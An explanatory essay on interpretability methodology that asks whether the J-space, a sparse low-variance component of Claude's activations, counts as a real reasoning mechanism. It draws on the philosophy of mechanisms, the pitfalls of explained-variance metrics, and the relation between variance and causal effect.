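# When a small, sparse part of a neural network's activations counts as a real mechanism

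## What is being claimed, and the case used throughout

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a large language model, and nobody knows in advance which parts of the network will do what. Researchers therefore look for parts that a person can understand. Sometimes they report a part that consists of only a few directions in a space of thousands of dimensions and explains a few percent of the variance there, yet some important ability seems to depend on it. Is such a part a real mechanism, or an artefact of the method that found it?

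In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the J-space, a component of the activity inside Anthropic's Claude models. The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance of that activity, but multi-step reasoning appears to depend on it.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

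A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, the network computes an activation, which is a vector (an ordered list) of usually several thousand numbers. Transformers, the type of network used in nearly all language models, keep a running activation called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds its own result to. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. Anything the network computes between the first and last layers can affect these scores only through the activations.

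A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a concept often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. Averaging is one way to find the direction. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply began, and subtracted the mean activation for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. Adding a good concept vector to an activation pushes the output towards the concept.

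Many researchers suspect that networks represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, a conjecture called superposition. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and the natural tool for describing an activation is a dictionary, a set of directions that usually outnumber the dimensions. With that many directions, the same activation can be written as a weighted sum in more than one way. For example, if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (3, 3) is three times the first direction plus three times the second, but it is also three times the third. Weighted averages of these two sums give infinitely many more. The activation alone doesn't determine which sum is right, so researchers usually prefer the one that uses the fewest directions. This approach, called sparse decomposition, approximates the activation as a weighted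 sum of only a few dictionary directions and leaves a remainder. For the activation (3, 2.8), the best approximation along (1, 1) alone is (2.9, 2.9), and the remainder is (0.1, −0.1).

The weighted sum of the few chosen directions is a component of the activation. Its share of variance is the fraction of the activations' squared variation around their mean that it reproduces. This share is nearly all of the variance in the toy example but almost none in the J-space, which makes the J-space an instructive case.

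To find out what a component does, researchers intervene: they change an activation while the network is processing a text and watch what changes downstream. They can inject a direction by adding it to the activation, ablate one by removing the activation's projection on it, or swap two concepts by exchanging the amounts of their directions in the activation. This is easy in software, where researchers can change any number at any layer, whereas neuroscientists can rarely set a single quantity inside a brain to a chosen value.

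The two kinds of measurement can disagree. A component may seem negligible by its share of the variance, yet intervening on it may suggest that the reasoning happens there. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, correctly warns that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information. Intervention results also need interpreting, because an edit can disturb a network in ways that have nothing to do with how it normally works.

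### How the J-space is built

The construction has three steps. It begins with a question about cause and effect: if the activation at some layer changed by a tiny amount, how would the network's final state change, now and at later positions in the text? For one prompt, calculus answers this with a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which every output number changes with every input number. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

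$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \quad \text{with } t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, where the imagined nudge occurs, and $z_{t'}$ is the final residual stream, at the end of the network, at position $t'$. The condition $t' \ge t$ restricts the effects to the same position or later ones, because this kind of transformer passes no information backwards in the text. The fraction with the curved d's is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over starting positions, affected positions and prompts. The prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text that resembles the model's training data. The result is one square matrix $J_\ell$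 for each layer.

In practice, the method differs from the formula in two ways. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the results, "final" means the second-to-last layer, because including the last block sometimes added noise to the readings. The published pseudocode also sums over $t'$ instead of averaging. If sequences have equal length and every pair of positions counts equally, this multiplies the whole matrix by a constant and doesn't change the directions.

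The Jacobian is averaged over unrelated contexts because, on a single prompt, it mixes the model's general disposition to output a word with how that sentence uses the concept. For example, a direction may raise the score of "eight" in a sentence about spiders but not elsewhere. Averaging keeps the effects that hold in general. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, matrices from as few as 10 prompts already beat the two older methods used for comparison.

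The second step multiplies the averaged Jacobian by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product $W_U J_\ell$, like $W_U$ itself, has one row per token, and each row is called a J-lens (Jacobian lens) vector. The row for "spider" at a given layer is the direction in which a small push at that layer most raises the score of "spider", on average, at this position or a later one. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the network's usual normalisation and unembedding, and sorts the scores to get a handful of top words. An older technique, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the unembedding matrix directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the last one. The two methods agree near the end of the network but differ in earlier layers, where the Jacobian corrects for the change of coordinates.

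For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the top J-lens words at intermediate layers include "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Much of the evidence about the J-space comes from two-hop prompts like this one, where the answer depends on an unstated intermediate fact, because the experimenter knows in advance what that fact should be.

In the third step the J-lens vectors serve as a dictionary. An activation $h$ is approximated by

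$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, $S$ is the small set of tokens chosen for this activation, the $a_i$ are their weights, and $k$ is the largest number of vectors allowed. An algorithm called gradient pursuit picks the vectors one after another so as to reduce the error. The J-space is the set of all points that such sums can reach exactly. An activation's J-space component is the nearest of those points, or in practice the algorithm's approximation to it, and the remainder is whatever that component fails to reproduce.

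Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary. They vary it between experiments but usually keep it at 25 or below, because beyond about 25 vectors, in the typical case, another one improves the fit no more than a random direction would. The limit matters because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together span the whole stream. With no limit on their number and with negative weights allowed, they could reproduce any activation perfectly, and the J-space would include every activation. The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of $k$ vectors, rather than a separate region of the network or a reserved block of dimensions. The word "space" is therefore misleading, and adding two members of the J-space can easily produce a point outside it. The J-space is small in the sense that a short list of words captures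 little of an activation.

Some limits follow from how the lens is built. It has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" shows up in pieces, if at all. A derivative describes the effect of tiny changes, but the readout applies $J_\ell$ to whole activations, so whether this extrapolation works has to be tested empirically. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth and find meaningful content from about layer 38 to about layer 92, after which the vectors just track the next token.

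The method selects directions for their average effect on the words the model outputs, so these directions are almost certain to influence what the model reports, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. The case for calling the J-space a mechanism of reasoning rests mainly on findings that the same directions also carry the unspoken steps of a calculation, which the selection method does not guarantee.

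### Five claims of rising strength

People who say that a small component "is real" may mean different things. *J-Space* lists three requirements for claiming to have found a representation: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation is used in different contexts. These are a sensible start, but they are too coarse for a component with a tiny share of the variance, because they omit comparisons with chance and with the other 90% of the variance. Five claims are worth distinguishing.

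The weakest claim is that the component is present above chance. When there are as many directions to choose from as tokens in the vocabulary, a few of them will fit part of any vector, even a random one. Explaining a few percent of the variance is therefore not evidence until someone repeats the procedure on something that lacks the supposed structure, such as an equal number of random directions, and subtracts the result. This claim is purely statistical, so testing it requires no intervention on the network. It would also be true of many patterns that the network never uses.

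The next claim is that the component carries readable information. The evidence is that an observer can use the component alone to predict something about the input or the computation that the observer did not put there. Two-hop prompts are a good test because "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer. Picking out striking word lists afterward is much weaker evidence, because people are good at finding meaning in a list of ten words. Even successful prediction does not show that the network uses the information, since a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can recover information that the network encodes but does not use. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

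Showing that the component affects behaviour requires changing it and, ideally, predicting which behaviour will result. If ablating a component makes the answers worse, any damage of the same size might have done so. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the component changed the answer from 8 to 6. Damage is a poor explanation for that result, because there are many wrong answers and only one fits the swap.

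A successful swap doesn't show whether the component is special. Information about spiders may sit in several places in the same activation, and an equally large edit to another of them might work as well. To call the component privileged is to claim that it affects behaviour more than other carriers of the same information, so the claim has to be tested by comparing them. Gurnee and colleagues show that J-lens swaps alter what the model reports, but note that a direction outside the J-space might have done equally well. They therefore split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, rescale the two to equal length and compare their effects. A component with 6% of the variance is interesting mainly because of how its effect compares with that of the other 94%.

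The strongest claim is that the component is a distinct working part of the network. A component can have more influence than every alternative it is compared with and still be a slice that the investigator's method has cut out of something larger. This claim therefore calls for evidence about boundaries and organisation, such as which layers write to the component and which take input from it, whether it begins and ends at definite depths, whether its loss harms some abilities and spares others, and whether methods with different assumptions find the same boundary. Gurnee and colleagues think that the J-lens captures the model's "workspace" only approximately and incompletely. The J-space, which a formula defines exactly, is thus distinct from the underlying working part it is supposed to resemble, and evidence that the J-space has causal effects is indirect evidence about that part.

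The claims rise in strength, but each needs its own evidence because a stronger claim can hold when a weaker one fails. A researcher can inject a direction that never occurs in natural activations and get a large change in behaviour. We would then learn how the network responds to a foreign input, but little about how it ordinarily operates. A component may also contribute to the network's computation even though no human can interpret it.

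### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

Philosophers of science have spent about 25 years asking what makes something a working part, mostly with biology in mind. Much of this literature starts from *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which analyses a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they produce regular changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, later philosophers mostly describe how scientists use the term and avoid giving necessary and sufficient conditions.

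There is broad agreement that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, give the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. They argue that the worm has mechanisms only for the particular things it does, and that a muscle or neuron counts as a component only relative to one of those. By the same reasoning, "Is the J-space a mechanism?" is an incomplete question because it leaves out what the mechanism is for. A complete question would be "Is the J-space component part of the mechanism by which Sonnet 4.5 answers two-hop prompts?", and its answer may differ from the answer for grammar. The entities in this mechanism would be the component's coordinates and the parts of the network that set and use them, and the activity would be passing an intermediate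 result from one computation to the next.

The best-known proposal for how to show that a part belongs to a mechanism is mutual manipulability, from Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part's activity is relevant to what the whole does if one can change the whole's behaviour by intervening on the part, and change the part's activity by intervening on the whole. Blood flow in the brain illustrates why both directions matter. It rises during many mental tasks, so changing the task changes the blood flow. But preventing the rise does not stop people from performing the task, so Craver concludes that blood flow is not a component of the mechanism. Likewise, a J-lens reading that no intervention backs up may change with the task without being part of the mechanism.

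Craver takes the notion of intervention from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), the leading modern version of the old idea that causes are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) puts it, handles for manipulating their effects. More exactly, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, set out Woodward's four conditions for an intervention on X with respect to Y. The intervention must cause X. It must act as a switch that overrides X's other causes. Any route by which it reaches Y must go through X. And it must be statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by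 a route that bypasses X.

An edit to an activation easily meets most of these conditions. The software sets the value, overriding the one the network computed, and the experimenter can choose the edit independently of the prompt. The condition about routes is harder to meet. J-lens vectors are not at right angles to each other, so a change along "spider" also changes the activation's projection on neighbouring vectors, possibly including the one for "eight". If the answer changes, the edit may have affected it by that route. Much of the work of testing a small component is blocking such side routes.

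### Can one intervene on a whole?

Craver's proposal ran into a logical difficulty, which Baumgartner and Gebharter work out in detail using *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaves release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, the tissue collapses, and the leaf moves. To satisfy mutual manipulability, someone must intervene on the leaf movement as a whole and thereby change the potassium release. But the movement cannot differ unless something in the cells differs too, so any intervention that changes the movement also changes some part of it. The change in the part cannot be an effect of the change in the whole, because a whole is composed of its parts and does not cause them. The intervention therefore reaches the parts by a route that does not go through the whole, which Woodward's condition about routes forbids. Philosophers call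 such an intervention fat-handed because it changes two things at once. Taken literally, Craver's test requires an experiment that is impossible for any mechanism.

Loosening Woodward's conditions to permit fat-handed interventions allows the experiment again. But if the touch affects both the movement and the cells directly, that alone explains why they change together, and the correlation is no evidence that one is part of the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter propose looking for a pattern across many experiments instead. If every known cause of the movement also disturbs the cells, composition is the best explanation, because it explains why nobody finds a cause that affects the movement alone. They concede that this inference is inductive and could always be wrong.

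Craver and colleagues reply that scientists start a process through its input and never intervened on the whole. In one experiment, the experimenter taps the worm's head and records whether a certain touch neuron fires while the worm reverses. In a second, the experimenter disables the neuron before the tap and checks whether the worm still reverses. In a third, the experimenter stimulates the neuron without any tap and watches for the reversal. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal link, and together they show that the neuron lies causally between input and output. Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the imposed activity to be of the same kind as the natural activity and in an overlapping range. For example, overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm with a hair can't. An experiment that relies on such extreme values doesn't show how the worm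 responds to touch.

These experiments carry over to a language model almost unchanged. The prompt is the input and the answer is the output. Reading the J-lens while the model processes a two-hop prompt corresponds to recording from the neuron. Ablation corresponds to silencing it, injection to stimulating it, and a swap does some of both. The matching condition also carries over, and it matters because some of the swaps that Gurnee and colleagues report use twice the natural strength. One has to ask of every such result whether the resulting activations lie within the range that ordinary text produces.

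In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that the revised account gives up what made the original attractive, a special relation between part and whole, because a component is now just a link in a causal chain. They also object that the test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but never that it doesn't. Craver and colleagues grant that a genuine component may fail the test. For example, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the blood's concentration alone, so removing one leaves that concentration unchanged.

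The first complaint seems tolerable in the study of neural networks. Someone who wants to know whether an unspoken "spider" leads to the answer 8 is asking about a causal chain, and loses little if philosophers decline to call its links constituents. The second complaint is more serious. Saying that reasoning happens in the J-space partly means that it does not happen in the remainder. An intervention on the remainder that has no effect cannot establish this by itself, because the J-space may be compensating for the disruption, as one kidney can for the loss of the other.

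## Measuring the share of variance

An approximation leaves some error at every token, and the share of variance compares those errors with how much the activations vary in the first place. Write $x_n$ for the activation at token $n$, $\hat{x}_n$ for its approximation (here, its J-space component), and $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation over all $N$ tokens. Then

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

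The double bars denote the length of a vector, so every term is a squared distance. A perfect approximation scores 1, or 100%. One that returns the mean for every token scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0, which happens in practice. Many papers instead report the fraction on the right, called the "fraction of variance unexplained".

### Several formulas under one name

Much of the work on measuring this share concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions from activations and rebuild each activation from a few of them. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that researchers compute "explained variance" in different ways. The formula above adds up the errors and the variation separately over all tokens, then divides one total by the other. The software library SAELens and the benchmark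 SAEBench instead computed a ratio for each token and averaged the ratios. A third version computes a share for each coordinate of the activation vector and averages the shares.

Different ways of averaging the share of variance can give very different results. For example, suppose the activations are six two-dimensional vectors: (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) twice and (0, −1) twice. Their mean is (0, 0). A component that projects onto the horizontal axis reproduces the two long vectors exactly and returns zero for the four short ones. The squared distances from the mean add up to 204 and the squared errors to 4, so the pooled share is 1 − 4/204, or 98%. Computed per token, the share is 100% for the two long vectors and 0% for the four short ones, which averages to 33%. Computed per coordinate, it is 100% for the horizontal and 0% for the vertical, which averages to 50%.

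These figures are all calculated correctly, but they weight tokens differently. Pooling gives most weight to the tokens whose activations are farthest from the mean, while averaging over tokens gives relatively more to those close to it. Heimersheim prefers the pooled version, which matches the usual definition in statistics, but found the two roughly proportional across a set of sparse autoencoders at the same layer. Either version therefore works for ranking dictionaries, as long as the same one is used for all of them.

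Heimersheim had mixed two definitions of explained variance in an experiment that replaced each activation in a small open model, Pythia-70M, with one of several thousand cluster averages. This crude method seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only sparse autoencoders with more than 100 active directions matched. With the same definition for both methods, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as ordinary sparse autoencoders and less than the better ones.

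The original calculation also did not subtract the mean. Without that step, the denominator is the sum of $\lVert x_n \rVert^2$, which includes the squared length of the mean. If that squared length is nine times the variance, an approximation that always returns the mean scores 90% instead of 0%. The effect was smaller in Heimersheim's data, where subtracting the mean with 4,096 clusters lowered the share from 80% to 72% at one layer and from 89% to 86% at another. The J-space formula has no constant term, so unless someone subtracts the mean from the activations first, some of the 25 or so J-lens vectors are needed to reproduce it.

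### Massive activations

In many transformers, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, often including the first position in the text. These values, called massive activations, depend little on the content of the text. Early layers write them, and attention in later layers concentrates on the positions that have them. They add to the variance because only a few tokens have them. If the values were the same at every token, subtracting the mean would remove them.

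A coordinate can account for most of the variance even if it is nonzero at only a few tokens. Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 at 2% of tokens and 0 at all others, and each of 4,000 other coordinates has a variance of 1. The variance of the first coordinate is 0.02 × 0.98 × 1,000², or 19,600, which is 83% of the total.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) computed the first principal component, the single direction along which activations vary most, in ten open models. In the middle layers, it held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In the most extreme case, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, a sparse autoencoder with 64 directions per token explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first principal component.

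The two figures are compatible because the unexplained fraction $U$ is a weighted average:

$$U = w_1 U_1 + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $w_1$ is the first principal component's share of the variance, $U_1$ is the fraction left unexplained along it, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the fraction left unexplained in all other directions. The dictionary reproduced the first principal component almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero. The other directions hold 0.112% of the variance, and the dictionary left about 33% of that unexplained, or 0.037% of the total, which gives the score of 99.96%. The overall figure understated the error in the other directions by a factor of about 890.

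A small share of the variance can also understate how much a component captures, if a few directions hold most of the variance. Something that reproduced everything in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations except the first principal component would account for only about 0.1% of the variance. If one direction held 80% of the variance and a component had no part in it, a component with 10% of the total would account for half of the remainder. The J-space's share of "at most 10%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations lies along their leading principal components.

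### Inputs, layers and rescaling

Massive activations occur at particular positions, so the measured share of variance can depend more on the choice of tokens than on the choice of dictionary. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component explained 96.6% of the variance over all tokens. When they excluded the first token of each text and recomputed the component, its share fell to 2.9%. Excluding the first token does not work for every model, since in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

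The length of the texts also affects the share of variance explained. A published dictionary for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens and 88.1% on texts of 2,049 tokens. Yet the fraction it missed outside the first principal component was nearly the same, 19% in one case and 18% in the other. The score was probably lower on the longer texts because first positions, whose variance is easy to explain, make up a smaller share of them.

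The makers of Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries, removed activations of extreme length from the training data. When tested on all tokens, one early-layer dictionary left 102% of the variance unexplained, so its explained share was negative. Delisle and Tan then excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations, and the unexplained fraction fell to 24%.

The share of variance a component holds also depends on depth. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component held 5% of the variance at the input, 59% after layer 2, about 93% in the next few layers and 45% near the end. In copies of the network with random weights, it held about 4–5% throughout, so training produces this pattern. Averaging over layers would mix quite different situations, and so would comparing components at different depths.

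Some researchers rescale the activations before measuring the share of variance. Dividing each activation by its length stops the long ones from dominating. Whitening goes further and rescales the space so that every direction has about the same variance, which removes the advantage of the first principal component. Both are legitimate, but they change what the share measures. For one dictionary trained on GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction when both were measured in the original coordinates. After normalisation, the ratio was only 1.03.

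### What the J-space figures are shares of

Gurnee and colleagues report three shares for the J-space, and quoting any of them as "the J-space's share of variance" invites confusion.

| Vector approximated | J-lens vectors allowed | Random control subtracted? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 16 | No | 6–7% (median) |
| Probe for an unstated intermediate | 25 | No | roughly 10–15% |
| Whole activation | median number active at that layer, about 25 | Yes | at most 10% |

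Each concept vector, as described earlier, is the activation on a single prompt minus the average for 100 other concepts. The median is over concepts and over the layers where the J-space has meaningful content. The probes come from two-hop prompts. To get a direction for "China", for example, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different cues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the mean over all the intermediate concepts. The last row is for the residual stream itself, at five layers.

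In the top two rows, "variance" means the squared length of a single vector. The component is the point of the J-space nearest to that vector, so the remainder is at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to that of the whole vector. A component with 6.5% of the squared length seems less negligible when measured by length, because it has about 25% of the vector's length (the square root of 0.065 is about 0.25).

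Concept vectors and probes are both computed by subtracting an average over many concepts. This removes whatever the concepts share at that position, including the prompt format and any massive activation that is the same for all of them. The probes are also averaged over several prompts, which removes much of what is specific to any one prompt. A whole activation retains all of this, along with grammar, position and everything else the network represents.

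The figure for whole activations is the share of variance that the J-lens vectors explain minus the share that an equal number of random directions explain. In a hypothetical case where the J-lens vectors explained 30% and the random directions 22%, the reported figure would be 8%. The figures for concept vectors and probes have no such deduction, so we can't conclude from 6–7% for concept vectors and 10% for whole activations that concept vectors lie further outside the J-space than activations in general. We also can't conclude from the gap between 6–7% for concept vectors and 10–15% for probes that unstated intermediates have a larger share of their variance in the J-space than other concepts do, because the calculation for probes used nine more vectors.

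The same paper contains two other percentages that aren't comparable. The oracle lens, an extension in which a trained model proposes short phrases in place of single tokens, explains 31% of the variance on average, but this is whitened variance, measured in the smaller model Haiku 4.5 and only at positions in the assistant's turns. The other percentage, about 15%, is the highest proportion of a sparse autoencoder's directions that lined up with the J-space at any layer, excluding directions that merely promote the next token. This is a proportion of directions, so it would be the same even if those directions accounted for almost none of the variance.

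### How many directions, and which ones

Allowing one more direction can never make the best possible fit worse, because its weight can be zero. The share of variance explained therefore rises with the number of directions allowed. When Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on GPT-2 with 32, 64 and 128 directions per token, the dictionaries explained 82%, 85% and 89% of the variance outside the first principal component. A larger dictionary also raises the share, because it has more directions to choose from. Doubling the dictionary's size while keeping the limit at 64 raised the share from 85% to 87%.

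Without the limits on number and sign, the J-space's share of variance would be 100%, so a figure of 6–7% is meaningful only together with the limit of 16 vectors. A curve of the share against the number of vectors would be more informative than any single point, especially next to the same curve for random directions.

The next difficulty is which directions the approximation uses. Sparsity sometimes picks out one sum from many, but it need not. Consider the target (1, 0, 0) and two pairs of directions, each direction of length 1 and at 60 degrees to the target:

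$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0\right),\ \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\ \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each pair adds up to the target exactly. Both sums use two directions with a weight of 1 each, and the pairs share no direction. Changing the angle or the plane gives infinitely many more such pairs. Delisle and Tan prove more generally that a signal along a single direction has infinitely many exact sparse reconstructions, some of them from directions nearly at right angles to one another.

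This happens in trained dictionaries. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the directions by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 in one run had no close match in another. The runs had built the first principal component from different directions, whose sideways parts cancelled as in the example. A small penalty on the size of the weights favours directions aligned with the target, because slanted ones need larger weights to reach it. The penalty raised the proportion of top-50 directions that matched across runs from 6% to 95%. The unexplained variance outside the first principal component stayed at about 14%, so the share of variance gave almost no indication of whether the runs agreed.

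J-lens vectors are computed from a formula rather than trained from a random start, so they do not have this instability. Several sums of these vectors can still approximate an activation almost equally well, and the list of words depends on the method of choosing among them. Gurnee and colleagues note that gradient pursuit gives a different and typically less redundant list than taking the vectors with the largest inner products. The share is better defined than the list, because the distance from the activation to the nearest sum is a single number even when several sums are equally near.

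But step-by-step algorithms do not always find that nearest point. For example, if we add to the first pair above a direction at 50 degrees to the target, in the plane of the second pair, an algorithm that starts with the best single match picks the new direction. If it can choose only one more, it can explain only 51% of the target's squared length, although the original pair explains 100%. The shares for concept vectors and probes are therefore lower bounds on what the best 16 or 25 J-lens vectors could achieve. The excess over random directions is neither a lower nor an upper bound, since the search may miss the best choice for both the J-lens vectors and the random directions.

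The example also shows why a share cannot be divided among individual directions. Each direction in the pair explains 25% of the target alone, but the two together explain all of it. If two directions are near-duplicates, each explains almost as much alone as both do together. Researchers who model brain responses often draw explained variance as overlapping circles, and Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025) warn against thinking of it this way in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram*. Separate shares are sure to add up when the directions are at right angles, but J-lens vectors are not. One can say that 16 of them together make up 6% of a concept vector, but not that "spider" contributes 2% and "web" 1%.

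### What a reported share must state

The J-space figure for whole activations comes with the layers, the number of vectors and the random control. The account of the measurement does not specify whether the ratio pools over tokens, whether it subtracts the mean, or how it treats tokens with massive activations. A share that others can interpret and compare needs to come with the following:

- the vector it is a share of (a whole activation, a concept vector or a probe), and the model and layer
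- the formula, including whether it subtracts the mean and whether it pools over tokens, averages over them or averages over coordinates
- any normalisation or whitening of the activations
- the kind and length of the texts, and whether first positions, special tokens and extremely long activations are included
- how much of the variance lies along the first few principal components, with the component's share of the variance outside them
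- the size of the dictionary, the number of directions allowed, any restriction to positive weights, and the algorithm that chose the directions
- the share that random directions reach under the same rules, given separately as well as subtracted
- the spread over tokens or concepts, since a median of 6% could describe a component that is always small or one that is usually absent and occasionally large

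## Why a small share of variance does not settle importance

A component's share of variance measures how much of the variation in activations lies along it. The component's effect on the output also depends on how strongly the rest of the network responds to that variation, which the share does not measure.

### Variance times squared slope

Suppose that an output number $y$, such as the score of the token "eight", is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $h$:

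$$y = g \cdot h + \text{constant}$$

The vector $g$ holds the slopes, the amounts by which $y$ rises per unit increase in each number. In a real network, this equation is a first-order approximation. It holds for small changes around a given activation, and $g$ is then one row of a Jacobian. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the table of their variances and covariances, then the variance of the output is

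$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = g^{\top} \Sigma\, g = \sum_i s_i^2 \lambda_i$$

The sum on the right runs over the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions at right angles to one another. The activations have variance $\lambda_i$ along the $i$-th component, and the output has slope $s_i$ along it, so each component contributes its variance times the square of its slope.

For example, suppose direction A has a variance of 99 and a slope of 0.1, and direction B has a variance of 1 and a slope of 3. A contributes 99 × 0.1², or 0.99, to the output variance, and B contributes 1 × 3², or 9. B therefore accounts for about 90% of the output variance with only 1% of the activation variance.

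When an output depends on two uncorrelated directions, the one with a fraction $p$ of the variance accounts for half of the output variance if its slope is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times the other's. This ratio is 3 when $p$ is 10%, about 4 when it is 6% and about 10 when it is 1%. A threefold difference in slope is not unusual, especially for the J-space, because Gurnee and colleagues chose its directions for their average effect on the model's words.

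The contributions can be separated only because the amounts of A and B are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would add 2.98 to the output variance, and this extra variance would belong to neither direction alone. A correlation of −0.5 would subtract the same amount. The weights of the J-lens vectors may also be correlated, so the J-space's share of the activation variance and an average slope are not enough to calculate its share of the output variance.

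The matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]$ combines the squared slopes for all of a network's outputs, where $J$ is the Jacobian on a single input. For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^{\top} M u$ is the average squared change in the output per unit step along $u$. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, estimated this matrix for an early layer of DINOv2-S, an image-processing network. They found that 64 of the layer's 384 directions accounted for 76.5% of the total sensitivity.

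They then distorted a photograph in two ways that changed the pixels by nearly the same amount. Of the squared change in the early activations, 14.3% lay along the 64 sensitive directions for heavy JPEG compression, but only 6.4% for colour noise. People rated the quality of the noisy picture much higher, at 4.47 against 1.66 for the compressed one. The noise changed the activations substantially, but mostly along directions that barely affect the output.

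The J-lens averages the Jacobians, while $M$ averages their squares. If a direction raises the score of "eight" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average slope is zero but its average squared slope is positive. The J-lens can therefore miss directions that have strong effects whose sign varies between contexts.

The slope must also include every route to the output. Some directions of the residual stream have large values but almost no direct effect on token scores, because the unembedding matrix maps them to nearly zero. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) ablated one such direction near the end of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found that the model's predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens. The effect shrank substantially when the factor by which the network rescales its activations was frozen.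 The direction evidently works largely by changing that factor, so a slope computed from the unembedding matrix alone would be misleading.

### Precedents in statistics

The same problem arises in regression, where statisticians often replace many correlated predictors with their principal components. By the early 1980s, several textbooks and articles recommended dropping the components with little variance. Jolliffe (1982) gave four counterexamples in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*. In one, from chemical engineering, a component with 0.06% of the variance was among the important ones.

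The height of the lowest clouds above an airport is a simple example. It depends on the humidity near the ground, which is indicated by the difference between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their sum varies a great deal and their difference very little. If each had a variance of 25 and their correlation were 0.98, the sum would have a variance of 99 and the difference a variance of 1, just like directions A and B. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, which also included the sea-surface temperature, the last principal component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4% of the variance and was by far the best predictor of cloud height.

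The algebra is the same for activations as for temperatures, but Jolliffe's slopes come from fitting a regression, so they may reflect correlation without causation. A derivative of the network, by contrast, describes what a small change would do. Jolliffe suspected that such cases are common, but four examples show only that they occur.

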